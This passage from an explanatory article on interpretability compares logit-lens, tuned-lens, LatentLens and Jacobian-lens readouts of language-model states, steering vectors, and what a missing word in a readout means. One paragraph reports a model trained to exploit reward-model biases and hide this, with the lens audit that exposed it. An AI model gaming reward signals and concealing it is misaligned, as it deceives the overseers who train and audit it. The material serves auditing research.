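| Qwen2-7B | Below 20% | Below 25% | Much higher with two encoders of three | Mostly 60–85% |

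A researcher using only the logit lens would conclude that most patches carry no meaning in the language model until late in the network, and that in three of the nine models they hardly ever carry any.

Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each patch was interpretable. Its input was the five words and the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was conceptually related to it, or named something elsewhere in the image. On 1,020 examples, GPT-5 agreed fairly well with human judges (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

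This test is lenient, and it may favour LatentLens. Captions contain many words for visible things, while a vocabulary contains many word fragments, so even a badly matched caption word is more likely to fit the picture. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may influence the judgments.

On two larger existing models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the share of patches that were interpretable with LatentLens at first averaged only 33% to 35%. In November 2026, the LatentLens team traced the low scores to "hub neighbours", a few stored states that were nearest to most patches whatever the image showed. These states also came from captions, which suggests that a caption word isn't enough for the judge to rate a patch as interpretable. Standardizing each number in the states removed the hubs, and the share then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across layers. So even a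 readout built to avoid the output matrix can look empty because a few entries crowd out the rest.

The tuned lens did not improve on the logit lens here, although it corrects for differences between layers. One likely reason is that it learns to reproduce the model's final prediction. Training scored these models only on the caption text, so they had no training in what to predict at an image patch. The difference between content and prediction is especially clear at patches that contain printed words. Where the image contained the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", which are plausible continuations of "couch".

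LatentLens shows that patch states resemble the states of words that fit the patch, but Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the model's answers depend on that resemblance.

### Steering towards a capital that no lens shows

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports a stranger kind of gap, in which a vector makes a model give answers that no lens could find in its states. The experiments use function vectors, which summarize a task:

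v = average state after prompts with solved examples − average state after bare prompts.

Adding a multiple of v to the last state of a bare prompt makes the model perform the task without examples. For country capitals on Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88.0% correct answers with the best of eight prompt wordings. The average over all eight was 66.5%. Yet when Nadaf applied the logit lens to the bare prompts, the capital's first token reached the top ten at most 5.6% of the time, even at the best layer. The tuned lens gave the same figure.

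The capitals task is an extreme case. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models. Both steering and the lens passed a 10% threshold in 58 of the 72 combinations, and only steering passed it in another ten. Nadaf concludes that function vectors work through directions that the output matrix doesn't read.

But there was little reason to expect the capital in those states. The lens read the model without the vector, and in that condition Llama gave the right capital only 8% of the time, compared with 84% after five solved examples. A model trained only to continue text may not treat "The capital of England is" as a question. Gemma 2 2B continues it with "a city of contrasts". The lens score may be low because the model wasn't going to name the capital.

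The answer shouldn't appear in the vector itself either. The same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it can't contain either name. Nadaf passed the vectors through the output matrix and got fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy.

The two accuracies also measure different things. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the five tokens the model generated, while the lens had to show the answer's first token straight away. When the task was to name a word's first letter, steering reached 96% on one model and the lens 4.7%, but a single letter can turn up in the generated tokens by chance.

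Another result suggests that the scoring explains much of the gap for capitals. After steering, the lens score for capitals was still at most 7.8% across all wordings and all later layers. But at the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's next-token prediction, so if the steered model named the capital immediately in 88% of cases, the lens should score at least 88% there. Either the capital came later in the output, or the scoring looked for the wrong form of its first token, such as "Paris" without the leading space, and neither would be evidence about hidden directions.

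Token matching could also explain a difference between models. On the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, a function vector for object colours raised the lens score from 1.2% to 91.8%, whereas Llama's and Gemma's scores barely moved on the tasks where the lens had failed. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write the answer into Mistral's states but work differently in Llama and Gemma. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* had to correct its scoring for Mistral, because the tokenizer puts a separate space marker before each digit and the code checked for that marker. If something similar happened with colours, any vector that made Mistral predict a space would seem to reveal the answer. A list of the tokens that counted as matches would show whether this happened.

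Nadaf also trained a small nonlinear network to predict the answer from the bare-prompt states. It put the capital's first token in its top ten for 39.6% of test prompts about countries it hadn't seen in training, compared with 12.5% for a control network trained on shuffled answers. This is some evidence that the states contain information the lenses didn't reveal. But few countries share a capital, so the correct capitals in the test were mostly not among the training answers. The network's successes may come largely from first tokens that several capitals share.

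The control mattered even more for colours. The network scored 82% to 88% on all six models, but the shuffled version did as well or better, at 88% to 99%. There are so few colours that a network can do well by listing the common ones. With the control taken into account, the network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had worked.

None of the three readouts explains the other five. These are only weak evidence that the answer is hidden in the state, because the unsteered model may not have computed it. The tuned lens was also a reduced version that could rescale and shift each number in the state but not combine numbers.

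### Can a lens predict where steering works?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, also from 2026, seems to contradict Nadaf, because it uses the logit lens to predict which concepts and layers researchers can steer. It tested 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each pair, the steering vector was the average state on prompts with one answer minus the average on prompts with the other. The lens's best accuracy on a pair had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering, depending on the model.

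Part of this comes from pairs where both numbers were near zero. Among pairs with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but still 0.84 to 0.93 on the two Qwen models and Llama.

One demonstration added a vector for "Paris" to prompts about London. With the vector added at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, where the lens could already recover some answers, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, where the lens recovered none, had no effect.

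The explanation given is that adding a vector d changes the scores by approximately

W_U norm(d).

A vector for "Paris" therefore works if it points along the readout row for "Paris", and the lens measures how well a concept lines up with the rows. This approximation leaves out the later layers, so it suits a vector that already encodes its answer. A function vector needs those layers to look up a different answer for each country, so it works best when added early, often ten or more layers before the lens can read anything.

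The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* gives general advice that is too broad: steering with a difference of averages will have negligible effects if the lens never exceeds 5% accuracy. Function vectors are also differences of averages, and Nadaf found that they could work below that level.

The same study also found a case where the logit lens missed information that another method could read. On geography questions, the logit lens was right at most 28% of the time on Gemma 2 2B, while a nonlinear network trained on such questions reached 100%. But that network could have learned to work out "German" from a state that contains only "Germany". The tuned lens is better evidence because it was trained on ordinary web pages, not on these questions. It raised accuracy at layer 22 from 26.0% to 69.8%, though it can also learn shortcuts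 from a state to a likely output. So a tuned lens can recover answers that the logit lens misses where the model is about to predict a word, even though it didn't help with image patches.

### How much of a state lies outside the token directions?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates how much of Claude's hidden state the Jacobian lens could show. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the state as closely as possible from a few lens vectors with nonnegative weights. They stopped adding vectors when another one helped no more than a random direction would, typically at about 25 in the middle layers. The lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same number of random directions did.

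Words might describe more than a tenth of what the model represents. The figure depends on the limit of about 25 vectors, and there are more token directions than dimensions, so a larger set could explain much more. Concepts without a single token also count as lying outside that tenth.

Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors from Claude's states after requests such as "Tell me about" a concept, then split each vector into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they asked Claude to think of an item in a category and swapped this part for another item's, the new item entered the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder instead, scaled to the same size, had this effect in 5%. A small part of the state therefore has most of the influence over what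 Claude says when asked, and the lens reads that part well.

Other behaviour depends on it much less. For example, Claude kept writing in Spanish after the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The full experiment used eight passages and four kinds of task. After the swap, Claude named the language as French, gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello" and gave "Franc" as the country's currency before the euro. But it still noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often for all four tasks, including those that the swap didn't affect.

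The swap covered only the question's tokens, so Claude could still use the passage's unmodified states when it continued the text. The experiment shows that continuing in Spanish doesn't depend on the word "Spanish" at the question's tokens, but it leaves open where the information Claude does use is stored.

A test with line lengths comes closer to showing that a model can have information that is missing from the readout. Claude continued passages whose lines all broke at about the same width, and it broke its own lines at roughly the right column, though the readout showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, Claude answered "46", and number tokens appeared in the readout at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the model's internals changed that answer to "65" but had no effect on where Claude broke lines. This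 pattern held across eleven passages.

The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence on their own, because a swap can do little when the readout contains no numbers to swap. The correct breaks matter more, because Claude must have tracked something like line length to produce them. It may have tracked the remaining space rather than a character count. Either way, a researcher who searched the readout for numbers would have wrongly concluded that Claude had no information about length.

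Grammar gave a similar result. When a passage's next word had to be an adjective, Claude supplied one. But with the same passage, the word "adjective" appeared in the readout only when Claude was asked for the part of speech.

The lack of meaningful lens readouts in roughly the first third of Claude's layers is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues checked for a real change at that depth without using the lens. They replaced a country's name with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, where readouts become meaningful, it jumped between the two. So the boundary reflects a real change in the model, but the early layers still contain information, since their states depended on which countries were in the blend.

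### When does a missing word count as evidence?

The answer depends on how often the readout finds a concept that is there. Call this hit rate r, let p be the probability that the concept is present before anyone looks, and suppose for simplicity that the readout never shows a concept that is absent. If the word doesn't appear, then

probability that the concept is present = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

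Suppose there is a 50% chance that a concept is present in the model's internals, and that the readout never shows a concept that is absent. If the readout detects 40% of the concepts that are present, a failure to show this one lowers the probability that it is present only to 37.5%. With a hit rate of 95%, the probability falls to 4.8%. A concept's absence from a list of tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, unless the researcher knows that the hit rate is high for that kind of concept, in that model and at those layers.

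A low hit rate can be misleading, as tests on a model with a hidden goal show. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score AI answers during training, and to conceal this. At the start of its answers, the Jacobian lens often had "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens, even on unrelated questions. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions, so an auditor who used only that lens might have missed the hidden goal.

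To estimate the hit rate, researchers need cases in which they know the concept is present. The line-length experiment includes a good one, since numbers appeared when Claude was asked for the length. This shows that the lens can detect line lengths, so their absence during ordinary writing is fair evidence that Claude wasn't holding them as number words, but not that it had no information about length.

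For capitals on Llama, a stronger test would start with the prompts that include five solved examples, since the model answers 84% of those correctly. It would count every form of the capital's first token, with and without a leading space, and repeat the readout at each generated token in case the name comes later. If the lens found most capitals under these conditions, its failure on bare prompts would be much better evidence that the model hadn't retrieved them there, but if it found few, that failure would be weak evidence.

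The test should also include a readout that doesn't depend on the vocabulary, such as a comparison with stored states or a trained network with shuffled answers as a control. Activation patching can then check for information that none of the readouts found. Researchers could copy the state from a bare prompt about France into a prompt about Japan that has solved examples, to see whether the answer changes from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A change would show that the state held at least enough to identify France, even if no lens had ranked "Paris" highly. If the answer stayed "Tokyo", they would need to show that the same patch works with a state from a prompt with solved examples, because patching the wrong layer or position would also leave the answer unchanged.
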